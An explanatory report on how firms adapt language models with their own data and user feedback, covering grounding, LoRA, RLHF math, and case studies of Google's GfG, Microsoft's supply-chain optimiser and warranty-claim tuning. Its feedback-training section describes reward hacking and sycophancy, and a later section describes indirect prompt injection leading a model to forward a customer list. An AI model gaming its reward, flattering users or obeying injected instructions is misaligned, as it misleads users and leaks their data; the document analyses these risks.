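# Combining large language models with company data and user feedback: the safety and quality risks

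## How company data and user reactions enter a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba build these models for general use, so they contain almost nothing about any one firm's customers, contracts or vehicles. A firm that wants answers about its own business has to adapt the model, and it has three main ways to do so, which many products combine. Grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant company documents when someone asks a question and placing them in the model's input. Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, often old company records. Feedback training means using people's reactions to the model's answers to train it.

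A dispatcher at a freight company might ask the firm's assistant, "Why is shipment 4417 late?" Without company data, a general-purpose model can only guess at a plausible cause, such as port congestion or bad weather. Each kind of adaptation improves on that guess by acting on a different part of the system, so it helps to know how the system is built.

### How developers make a general-purpose model

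Developers first pre-train the model on enormous quantities of books, web pages and computer code. They repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word better. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a Meta model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and stray calendar entries. A model with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

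That further training starts with example answers, which show the model what a good reply looks like. People then compare replies, and developers use the comparisons for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scores well. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022, using roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Leading developers now run many such rounds and add tasks that software can check, such as mathematics.

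In these later rounds, developers also train the model to refuse requests they consider harmful. A company that trains the model again therefore changes the same weights that these refusals depend on.

### Grounding

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, follows the usual sequence. According to Microsoft's documentation, the system first builds an index of the organisation's files. The index stores keywords, and it also stores passages as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a search for "late" can find a notice that says "held at customs".

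When the dispatcher asks about shipment 4417, Copilot searches the index and keeps only material that the dispatcher already has permission to open. It adds this material to the question, sends both to the language model, and checks the index again before returning the answer. If the search finds this morning's customs notice, the answer might be that officials are holding the shipment because a certificate of origin is missing. This process does not change the model's weights, and Microsoft states that it does not train its foundation models on the prompts, the responses or the retrieved data.

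Permissions are a major reason for this design. Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft chose grounding because fine-tuning is expensive and the resulting model may not respect permissions. A search can check each user's permissions, but a fine-tuned model has the same weights for everyone who uses it.

The search still depends on what is in the index. Copilot picks up edits to indexed documents immediately, but it adds new files from shared SharePoint sites (Microsoft's document stores) only once a day. An answer given in the afternoon could therefore miss a customs notice filed that morning.

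In another version of grounding, the model writes database queries instead of reading documents. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model turns a planner's question into a query and the company's own software runs it. The records can stay in house, but the model still receives any figure it has to put into a sentence.

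Supplying a model with facts has limits when the task needs skill. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software firm whose in-house programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 percent of the firm's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of leading models to around 60 percent, but each response then took about two minutes.

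### Fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, the freight company might export several years of support tickets, using each customer's question as the input and the clerk's reply as the target. Training software measures the probability the model assigns to the recorded reply and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After enough tickets, the model writes in the firm's format, uses its status codes and reproduces its usual explanations for delay, but it does not learn the current position of shipment 4417. If the clerks blamed customs in most of the old tickets, the tuned model will tend to blame customs too. The clerks' mistakes and the customers' names also go into training unless someone removes them.

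The firm can choose how much of the model to alter. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W to give W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, which is the width of the thin matrices, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Anyscale's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA vs Full-parameter* notes that these extra numbers form a checkpoint separate from the original model.

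Sources disagree about how much quality LoRA loses compared with full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* relays research showing that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67 percent of the computing. Thinking Machines Lab, which did that research, also found the two equivalent for reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. Anyscale expects slightly higher quality from full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices, so equal scores on the target task do not guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, began with fairly simple LoRA tuning. According to Lorica, the targeted tasks improved but other capabilities deteriorated.

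In continued training, a firm resumes pre-training on its own raw records, including manuals, manifests and correspondence, instead of using question-and-answer pairs. This can change what the model contains about a whole field. Firms usually mix in general text to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. Thomson Reuters did this after its LoRA trials, starting from Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. It trained the model on a mixture of 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of legal, regulatory, news and other text, then on answers and judgements. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, put the computing cost of the final run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole development at about $40 million, most of which went on research, infrastructure and experiments.

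### Feedback training

If the dispatcher gives the assistant's answer a thumbs-down, that is explicit user feedback. Asking the same question again, closing the window or pasting the answer into an email to the customer is implicit feedback, which software can also record. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. A repeated question may mean that the first answer was wrong, or only that it was too long.

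Developers also pay raters to judge answers against written guidelines, usually by choosing between two replies to the same prompt. Lambert gives an example of a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Guidelines can require raters to put accuracy before charm, but a rater at an outside vendor doesn't know where shipment 4417 is. The dispatcher may know a lot about the shipment but reacts before the outcome is clear, and can give "It should arrive tomorrow" a thumbs-up today. In both cases, the label records that somebody preferred an answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often just the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong. Some companies use user reactions only to compare versions of a model, not for training.

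Where a company does train on comparisons, it commonly builds a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer and expresses the prediction as a score, r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

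The language model then writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning produces a new version. The usual objective is to maximise expected reward minus beta times the divergence from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the new version being trained and π₀ is the starting model. The expected reward, E[r(x, y)], is the average score of the new version's answers. The divergence, D, measures how far the new version has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the new version to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers that the new version writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new version favours text that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. Beta sets how heavily divergence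 counts against reward, so a higher beta keeps the new version closer to the starting model.

Lambert derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For example, a model might have only two possible answers about shipment 4417. "No scan since Tuesday, cause unknown" is true, has a starting probability of 80 percent and scores 1. "It should arrive tomorrow" is a guess, starts at 20 percent and scores 2, because users like to hear it. The guess rises to 23 percent with a β of 5, 40 percent with a β of 1 and 93 percent with a β of 0.25. No value of β makes the true answer more likely than it was at the start, because the penalty only limits how far the model moves, while the labels determine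 the direction.

This is a small case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score through behaviour that the people who set the score did not want. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes the penalty as serving both to prevent reward hacking and to preserve the model's command of language. Lambert's examples of reward hacking include long, confident answers that help nobody, rare words repeated because of a quirk in the reward model, and sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. Typically, the reward keeps climbing during such a run while real quality rises, peaks and then falls. Lambert regards some of this as unavoidable because a learned score only approximates what people want.

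### Who can change what, and how fast

The methods differ most in what happens after someone discovers a mistake.

| Method | What it can change | What it cannot do | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The facts available for a particular answer | Teach a skill, or correct a false document | Correct or remove the document, or tighten its permissions; the change takes effect once the index catches up |
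| LoRA | Style, skill at a task, refusals | Keep facts current, or hide them from some users | Detach the added weights |
| Full fine-tuning and continued training | All of the above, and knowledge of a field | Keep facts current, or hide them from some users | Reload a saved copy; removing one record's influence generally means training again without it |
| Feedback training | Which answers the model favours | Establish that the favoured answers are true | Reload an earlier version, and discard the bad labels before the next run |

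Several parties control these steps. The model maker chooses the pre-training data, and nobody who later adapts or uses the model can change that choice. Chen and colleagues say they have full control over Thomson Reuters' private data but none over the data used to train the open model they built on. The company adapting the model selects the records, collects the labels and decides when to release a new version. The host, which runs the model on its servers, may be a third company, and it can reroute requests or add instructions without the customer seeing. When Chen and colleagues tested rival models through such services, they could not rule out either practice.

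Users have the least control. In Copilot, they can switch off the assistant's access to their work data, as Microsoft's support pages explain, and they decide what to ask and how to react. Even administrators, who can exclude a SharePoint site from the index, cannot turn off semantic indexing.

### Quality risks and safety risks

The quality risks of adaptation are that answers become wrong, stale or worse than before. For example, the assistant might misread the customs notice, repeat yesterday's location, or get worse at arithmetic after training on tickets. Safety risks are risks of harm, such as the model helping someone falsify a customs declaration, showing a driver another customer's contract, or manipulating the person who relies on it.

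An outsider can also cause a safety failure through prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in outside content such as an email or a web page. For example, a carrier's message about shipment 4417 could contain a hidden instruction to forward the customer list. Grounding would place that instruction in the model's input along with the delivery date.

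Leaks need different remedies depending on where the data sits. Training can leave passages in the model's weights, especially rare or often-repeated ones, and a persistent user may be able to extract them. A grounded system may instead fetch a file that the user should not have access to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a defence against memorisation does not fix overly permissive retrieval.

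Quality and safety can also move in opposite directions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the large Thomson model averaged 78.5 percent, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. A firm that looked only at the average would have missed that robustness, which the researchers class under safety and values, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. Political neutrality, in the same class, rose from 51.5 to 97.3.

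### How common company-tuned models had become by 2026

The market-research firm Forrester lists Thomson among the preceding year's releases, along with Tenet from the legal software company Harvey, TravelersLLM for insurance underwriting, marketing models from Optimizely, and Tech Mahindra's Indus for Hindi. Lorica adds Cursor, Cisco and Reddit. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and tune, made such models affordable to build. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that the open-weight share of traffic through a gateway run by the software company Vercel rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026.

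That figure covers one gateway and includes untuned models. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found open-weight models "far from the norm" in large companies that same August, and Forrester describes the flow of tuned models as "a relative trickle" across most enterprises. Even at Thomson Reuters, the firm's own model handles only 5 to 10 percent of the model computing in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. Grounding requires far less effort from companies. Microsoft builds an organisation-wide index for every Microsoft 365 Copilot customer, without any action by the customer's administrators.

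## Google's model trained on its own engineering records

Google has trained a version of its Gemini model on its own engineering records. The company calls it Gemini for Google, or GfG, and uses it internally to write, repair and explain code. Google's repository contains billions of lines of code and relies on in-house libraries, design patterns and programming languages that rarely appear in public training data.

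The training data came to about a trillion tokens, five times the size of Thomson Reuters' mixture. In *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容*, a report for the Japanese news site ITmedia, 山下 (2026) writes that it included code-review comments with the changes that followed, internal documents, questions and answers, and operating logs. Google published a sample breakdown by task, for illustration only, in which code generation made up 25 percent, timelines of engineers' work 23 percent, issues and their fixes 22 percent, and complete code changes 20 percent. Google chose the real proportions by training small models on different mixtures and comparing their scores before the large run.

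### How a record becomes a training example

Google stores a snapshot of the code whenever an engineer saves a file, and a log whenever someone builds the software (turns the source code into a program that can run). In *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, Johnston and Tang (2024) explain how an earlier Google model was trained on these records. Their software finds when a build broke and when it next succeeded in the same workspace, and makes a training example from the two. The input is the error message and the code at the first failure, and the target is the difference between that code and the version that worked.

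Suppose an engineer passes a customer's ID as text to a function that expects a number. The build fails, two attempted repairs also fail, and the third works. The training example pairs the original broken code and its error with the successful edit, and omits the failed attempts. The label reliably shows that the build succeeded. But an engineer can also make a build succeed by deleting the line that caused the error, and the log would record that as a fix too.

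Finished code changes need more reconstruction because the repository doesn't keep the work that led to them. Google therefore modelled plausible intermediate steps, such as code searches, opened files and reasoning, and trained GfG on them. These steps, which make up part of the trillion tokens, are informed guesses about how engineers worked.

A model also has to learn when to leave code alone. Google's Smart Paste feature suggests corrections after a developer pastes code into a file. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2025) found in *Smart Paste* that developers immediately edited 72 percent of pastes. Early versions of the model, trained only on those pastes, suggested changes too often and annoyed developers. Acceptance improved after the team added the other 28 percent as examples where the right output was no change. The team also discarded logs more than four months old so that the model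 would not suggest obsolete libraries. When they checked about 200 examples by hand, over 80 percent looked like plausible fixes. They relied on the volume of data, more than 7 million examples, to outweigh the rest.

Other training examples come from developers' reactions to the model's edits. In Google's Transform Code feature, a developer highlights some code and describes the change in ordinary language. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) reports that Google logs the request, its context, the highlighted code and the model's edit. Google also records whether the developer accepted, rejected or rewrote the edit. It can then train the next model to imitate accepted edits. People with relevant expertise review these examples, and Google mixes them with Gemini's usual example answers in the last stage of training. User feedback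 here helps choose the fine-tuning examples, which doesn't require a reward model.

### How further training erased older skills

Google first took Gemini at the end of pre-training and continued training it on internal data. The model became very good at working on Google's existing code but much worse at other things. Google then tried again from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data. The scores below are the percentages of problems that each version solved on the first attempt.

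| Version | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| Internal training from the end of pre-training | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Internal training from an earlier point, with original data mixed in | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The collapse in the middle row is an example of catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied since at least 1989, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). If none of the new examples resembles a programming contest, training doesn't penalize changes that ruin the model's contest skills. The damage also grows with the amount of specialist training. In *EvoLM* (2025), a model with a billion weights gradually lost general ability as researchers extended this training from zero to 50 billion tokens.

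The most common defence, mixing in older general data, is called data replay. If a share ρ of the examples is replay, training minimises

(1 − ρ) · L_company + ρ · L_original

where each L is the model's average prediction error on that kind of data. With ρ at zero, the original data have no influence at all. A higher ρ protects more of the old skills but leaves less of the budget for the company's material.

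Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured this trade-off on legal and German text. More replay reduced forgetting but weakened learning of the new field. Their method measures how much the model's error on each old example has risen since training began and replays those where it has risen most, so ρ does not have to be fixed in advance. Trained on legal text with this method, a 12-billion-weight Nvidia model lost an average of 4.9 points on general tasks, compared with 6.7 when replay was fixed at 10 percent. It learned the legal material equally well in both cases.

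Google could replay Gemini's original training data because it owns them, but a company that downloads somebody else's model usually can't do the same. When Thede and colleagues adapted Alibaba's Qwen, whose training data are unavailable, they used Nvidia's data as a substitute. Replay still reduced forgetting a good deal, but their method's advantage over replaying a fixed share of data shrank on the task tests. They attributed this to a poor match between the substitute data and the abilities they were testing.

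Google also changed when it added the internal data. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during pre-training. Google started from a checkpoint saved before the final phase and added the data there, a method it calls mid-training. Google does not test why this helps, but other research suggests reasons. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training so that the model settles. Continued training on new data often means making larger adjustments again. In *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), models forgot less when their training schedule avoided this complete decline in the size of adjustments. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can itself leave a model more fragile when someone changes its weights later. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models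 that learned English and then Spanish forgot less when the adjustments during the second stage were gentler.

Replay and the earlier checkpoint together recovered about 80 percent of the loss in data science and 70 percent of the loss in competitive programming. The repaired model still solved 15 percent fewer data science problems and 28 percent fewer contest problems than Gemini. Google published no scores for either method alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

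### Whether general ability survived

Google's researchers conclude that the model kept its fundamental intelligence and its ability to reason about images as well as text. Their main evidence is the ratio of GfG's score to Gemini 2.5 Pro's on each test. The ratio was 1.05 both on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real bugs in open-source software, and on Google's internal engineering tasks. On the Aider editing tests, it ranged from 0.94 to 1.13, depending on the format in which the model had to write its changes.

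Outside coding, GfG did slightly better than Gemini on abstract puzzles (1.04) and graduate-level reasoning (1.03). It did slightly worse on hard mathematics problems (0.99), questions that combine pictures and text (0.96) and olympiad mathematics (0.94). On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many disciplines, the ratio was 0.84.

Google calls the last two results "marginal variances". That is arguable for olympiad mathematics, but the ratio of 0.84 means that GfG scored about one-sixth lower than Gemini, the largest drop in either set of benchmarks. Google does not give the underlying scores, so the ratio could mean a fall from 20 to 16.8 percent or from 50 to 42 percent. Google also gives no margins of error.

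The claim is therefore too strong, though it has some support. The six ratios average about 0.97, far from the collapse of the first attempt, but that average includes a sizeable loss on the hardest specialist questions. The contest scores also suggest a loss. GfG got better at changing Google's existing code but worse at some unfamiliar problems that it had to solve from scratch. A company that used one tuned model for both its programmers and its chemists might notice these losses, though an engineer updating an old advertising system may never do so.

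### Overloaded experts and clashing formats

Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many modules called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. During pre-training, groups of experts come to specialise in particular subjects or tasks. Narrow training data then cause the router to send far more tokens to some experts than to others, as *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) explains. In that study's runs of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, a single expert took up to 20 percent of the load, compared with about 3 percent under an even split.

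Google's internal data were so uniform that the router kept sending tokens to the same experts. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, so the system dropped the excess, and those tokens went through the layer without any expert processing them. GfG's scores stopped improving about 45 percent of the way through the run. Google found the cause and changed how the router distributes tokens, but has not published the new rules. It caught the problem because it was testing checkpoints throughout the run. A company that tested only the finished model would have paid for the rest of the training before finding the problem.

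A different problem came from data that Google had added to improve reasoning, written in a style called ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action. After post-training, the model was worse at function calling, where it has to write a request to another program in exactly the right form. Google says the habit of writing long reasoning interfered with the strict syntax. Early attempts to put internal records into custom formats also caused problems, and Google went back to the formats used in Gemini's pre-training. Google does not blame either problem on inaccurate records, so checking their facts would not have prevented the damage.

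### What the test on 29,000 developers measured

In September 2025 Google ran a blind A/B test with 29,000 developers over seven full working days, randomly giving each developer either GfG or standard Gemini. The developers worked mostly through a coding agent that plans a task, edits several files and corrects itself after running tests. The larger Pro models accounted for 97 percent of the use.

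The average number of iterations per turn was 23.1 percent lower with GfG than with Gemini, which Google takes to mean that developers needed fewer exchanges to get what they wanted. Each turn took 8.9 percent less time. Developers accepted 4.5 percent more of the suggested blocks of code and submitted 11 to 14 percent more changes made with the agent. Code survival was 16.8 percent higher. All these figures are relative, so if half of the lines had survived with Gemini, about 58 percent would have survived with GfG.

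山下 defines survival as the share of AI-written lines that nobody has altered after 14 days. Google has also described it as the share of accepted code that remains in final submissions. On either definition, survival is more informative than acceptance, because a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GfG's advantage was nearly four times as large on survival as on acceptance.

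Smart Paste shows that acceptance rates are only loosely tied to a model's quality. Nguyen and colleagues raised its acceptance rate by 30.4 percent by keeping suggestions on the screen for at least two seconds when a developer moved the cursor or scrolled. The rate also rose gradually with no change to the model, as developers learned to accept imperfect suggestions and fix them. Research cited in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of JetBrains' programming tools, found that developers often accept code and put off checking it. If a company trains on its acceptance logs, unchecked code enters the training set along with the good suggestions.

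The same signal also appears on both sides of Google's experiment. Acceptance logs helped to train GfG and to choose between its checkpoints, and then acceptance served as one of the measures of success. Some improvement on that measure was to be expected, whether or not the code was any better. (Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model on users' behaviour every few hours, so its loop is far tighter.)

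Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality, because code with an unnoticed bug can survive too. The submitted code had presumably been through Google's normal tests and reviews, which is some reassurance, but Google reports no defect rate for the two groups. Johnston and Tang had checked quality more thoroughly in their earlier test of the build-repair tool, which half of Google's developers had for 11 weeks. They detected no difference between changes made with and without the tool in how often engineers had to withdraw them, or in how often automatic checks found new faults such as memory corruption. The gain in output was only about 2 percent, but the evidence that the tool did no harm is stronger than anything published from the GfG trial.

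The blinding was also imperfect. Developers in the Gemini group complained that the model had got worse, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get GfG back. This is good evidence that they noticed the difference, but it also suggests that they were already used to GfG, so some of the gap may reflect a week of adjusting to an unfamiliar model.

Google also describes large projects that used GfG. In its advertising division, moving from 32-bit to 64-bit ID numbers took an estimated half the time it would have taken manually, and AI wrote 80 percent of the code changes. Another system has made more than 6,400 changes to improve efficiency, and Google puts their success rate in production above 99.5 percent. Those projects had no comparison group using standard Gemini, so they are weak evidence of what the internal training added.

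### Grounding, refusals and leaks

Google did not measure GfG against a standard Gemini grounded in the same records. That comparison would have been useful because the standard model did worst on internal build rules and imports, which are facts that a good search might have supplied.

The Chinese company Tencent has made a smaller comparison of this sort. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, used 120,000 files of the company's C++ code either to fine-tune a model or as a library for it to search. The models then had to predict the next line of code from the previous twenty, in 50,000 test cases. Without adaptation, the best of six models got about 28 percent of the lines exactly right. Both methods helped a lot. Grounding was more accurate than fine-tuning, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone. Keyword search worked best for finding examples. The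 largest of these models had only 7 billion weights, and predicting one line is much easier than running a coding agent, so the ranking may not hold for GfG. Still, Google has not shown that training on a trillion tokens helped more than improving the search would have.

The comparison is also dated. Google used Gemini 2.5 Pro because its internal benchmark records were most complete for that model, although Gemini 3 already existed when Google published the results. By November 2026, Google had released a much later model to developers (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026). A stronger general model might need less help with internal code or make better use of the same training. To find out, Google would have to adapt the new model and repeat the trial.

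The published results contain no test of refusals. GfG does have one advantage, because it was trained on the internal data before it went through Gemini's post-training, the stage that normally teaches refusals. A company that tunes a finished assistant adds its data after that stage, and in a later case, tuning on customer-support transcripts weakened a model's refusals. But Google also mixed internal examples into post-training, and without before-and-after scores, the effect on GfG's refusals is unknown.

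The results also do not include a test for leaks of confidential information. Google anonymised the interaction logs it used in post-training, which removes names but may leave a password in an error message or the details of an unannounced product. If GfG memorised such a passage, it could repeat it to any of its users. One standard check is to plant invented secrets in the training data and then try to make the finished model repeat them.

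## Supply-chain records in planning and freight systems

Supply-chain records show what people ordered, shipped, sold or repaired, but not whether they made the best choice. A shipment can arrive without trouble even though a better choice was available. When Google trains a model on build logs, by contrast, it at least knows that the repaired code ran.

Companies combine supply-chain records with language models in two main ways. Microsoft, which plans deliveries of servers to its data centres, uses the language model only to translate planners' questions into code for conventional software. Pallet, which builds AI agents for freight companies, fine-tunes a model on records of past operational work and lets the model make decisions.

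### Following one question through Microsoft's system

Microsoft chooses suppliers, delivery dates and locations with an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest plan meeting a list of constraints. Most planners who check the result are not optimisation specialists, and getting an explanation from the engineers could take days. Microsoft therefore put a language model between the planners and the optimiser.

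*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with an imaginary coffee company that has three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. The optimiser chooses x(s, r), the number of units that roastery r buys from supplier s, and the deliveries to each shop. It minimises the total cost of buying, roasting and shipping while meeting every shop's demand and staying within every supplier's capacity. In the cheapest plan, roastery 2 buys from suppliers 1 and 2. A planner then asks, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?"

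1. The system adds worked examples of questions and code to the planner's question and sends everything to the language model.
2. The model writes code that adds one constraint, x(1, 2) = 0.
3. A safeguard checks that the code is valid. If it isn't, the model tries again or the planner gets an error message.
4. The optimiser finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the new constraint.
5. The model receives the result and writes a comparison with the old plan.

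The model does not work out the plan itself, but errors can still enter at almost every step. The question may be ambiguous. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether a factory could be used "better", which might mean lower costs, higher output or steadier output. The model may also write the wrong constraint. For example, the code x(2, 1) = 0 would ban shipments from supplier 2 to roastery 1. If the planner had asked about something else, the code would still be valid and pass the safeguard, and the optimiser would correctly solve the wrong problem. The planner has one partial check, because an extra constraint can never make the cheapest plan cheaper, so an answer that reports a saving from adding one must be wrong.

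The optimiser also assumes the prices, capacities and demand in the company's records are correct. If they are wrong, the plan will be bad even when every later step works perfectly.

Li and colleagues got 93 percent accuracy on average in tests on five scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report about 90 percent for the version that Microsoft's planners use, also with GPT-4. A newer model would probably translate more questions correctly, but it would not fix wrong records. To limit the damage from the remaining errors, Microsoft supports only the most common what-if questions and uses the altered plan only for comparison with the existing one. It estimates that the system cuts the time planners spend investigating the optimiser's decisions by about 23 percent.

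Simchi-Levi and colleagues next describe a riskier use. If a winter storm closes a factory for a week, the planner could ask for a new plan that avoids the factory and then carry it out. The researchers would not let the language model write an entire planning model from a description. In their experience, this worked for simple supply chains but not reliably for industrial ones, and they had no good way to check the result.

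### Why stock levels suit grounding

Most planning questions depend on facts that change, such as how many units a warehouse holds. Microsoft's system looks these up when somebody asks. A fine-tuned model would go on giving the old figure until its next training run, and nothing in the answer would show its age. Pallet budgets for refreshing its model once a month, which is fine for a way of working but much too slow for stock. (A search can return old information too, as Amazon's outdated wiki shows in the next section, but someone can correct the page.)

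When facts don't change, fine-tuning can be more accurate than grounding. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three models of about 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about 2024 events that happened after the models' original training. The unadapted models got 28 to 33 percent right, compared with 65 to 75 percent with grounding and 81 to 88 percent after fine-tuning on questions and answers. Continued training on the raw articles produced only 32 to 39 percent. The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had practised on similar questions about the same events. Even so, the main reason to look up stock levels is that they change often.

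Training on new facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first checked which facts Google's PaLM 2 model could already supply, such as who founded an organisation or where a town is. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of familiar and new facts. The model learned the new facts much more slowly. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. A simple formula fitted the results well:

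accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · N

K is the share of the training examples that were familiar and that the model had learned, and N is the share that were new and that it had learned. If half the examples are new and the model learns all of them, the formula gives 36.4 percent. If it learns only the familiar half, the formula gives 40.6 percent. (Both figures are low because the test contained many obscure facts.)

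Gekhman and colleagues found the most damage when they trained the model only on new facts and continued until it had memorised them all. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably supplied before this training was 55.8 percent, compared with 95.6 percent when they stopped early. Stopping early protects the old facts, but the model learns few of the new ones that a company would want to add.

Later work offers a solution to this dilemma. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in small open models. Accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set reached 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the researchers penalised the model for moving away from the predictions of a copy saved early in training, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as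 many new facts as it did without the penalty. LoRA did not protect accuracy as well.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the damage came mainly from new names that resembled existing ones. Training on made-up cities caused errors about real cities, while training on random codes did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. Shipment numbers might therefore be safer to train on than the names of new suppliers, although the researchers did not test company records. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists similar harm from new facts in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

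### Training on two million warranty claims

Fine-tuning is better suited to knowledge that changes slowly, such as how mechanics usually deal with a particular fault. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used about two million vehicle warranty claims from PCMI, which makes software for insurers and car manufacturers. Each claim contains the customer's complaint, the technician's diagnosis and a description of the repair. The researchers used LoRA to train a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights to write the repair description from the complaint and diagnosis.

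People then compared the answers to 200 test claims with the recorded repairs. The table shows what percentage of answers contained a usable repair, and what percentage of those usable answers closely matched the record.

| Model | Usable answers | Match, all records | Match, clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 56.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek with format instructions | 29.5 | 64.4 | 71.2 |
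| Qwen with format instructions | 97.5 | 62.1 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 81.5 | 92.0 |

The first row is weak evidence because 8 percent of 200 claims is only 16 answers. Qwen is a fairer comparison because nearly all its answers were usable, and the fine-tuned model still beat it by 19 points.

Technicians had written the records in a hurry, with abbreviations, misspellings and passages copied from other claims, and some of the repair fields contained billing notes. Mo and colleagues removed duplicates and administrative text, standardised the wording and discarded the worst claims, but they could not find every bad record. For the last column, they selected test claims with a clear and consistent repair. The fine-tuned model scored 10.5 points higher on these claims without any further training, so part of its apparent error rate came from the records used to mark it. The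 clean claims may also have been easier, since the other models gained 6 to 8 points on them. The researchers did not compare models trained on the records before and after cleaning, so it is unknown how much the bad records harmed the training.

Fine-tuning on the records corrected the popular misconception that a punctured tyre sidewall can be repaired. American safety guidance treats this damage as generally beyond repair, so the garage should replace the tyre. Of 2,953 claims that mentioned sidewall damage, only 4 recorded a repair. The fine-tuned model recommended a repair once. DeepSeek with format instructions recommended one 262 times and Qwen 65 times, apparently because general writing about cars often mentions patching a puncture.

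The model recommended the right repair in this case because the garages had made it. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the recorded repair and did not check whether that repair fixed the vehicle. If garages had routinely patched sidewalls, the same training would have produced a model that recommended patching them and scored just as well.

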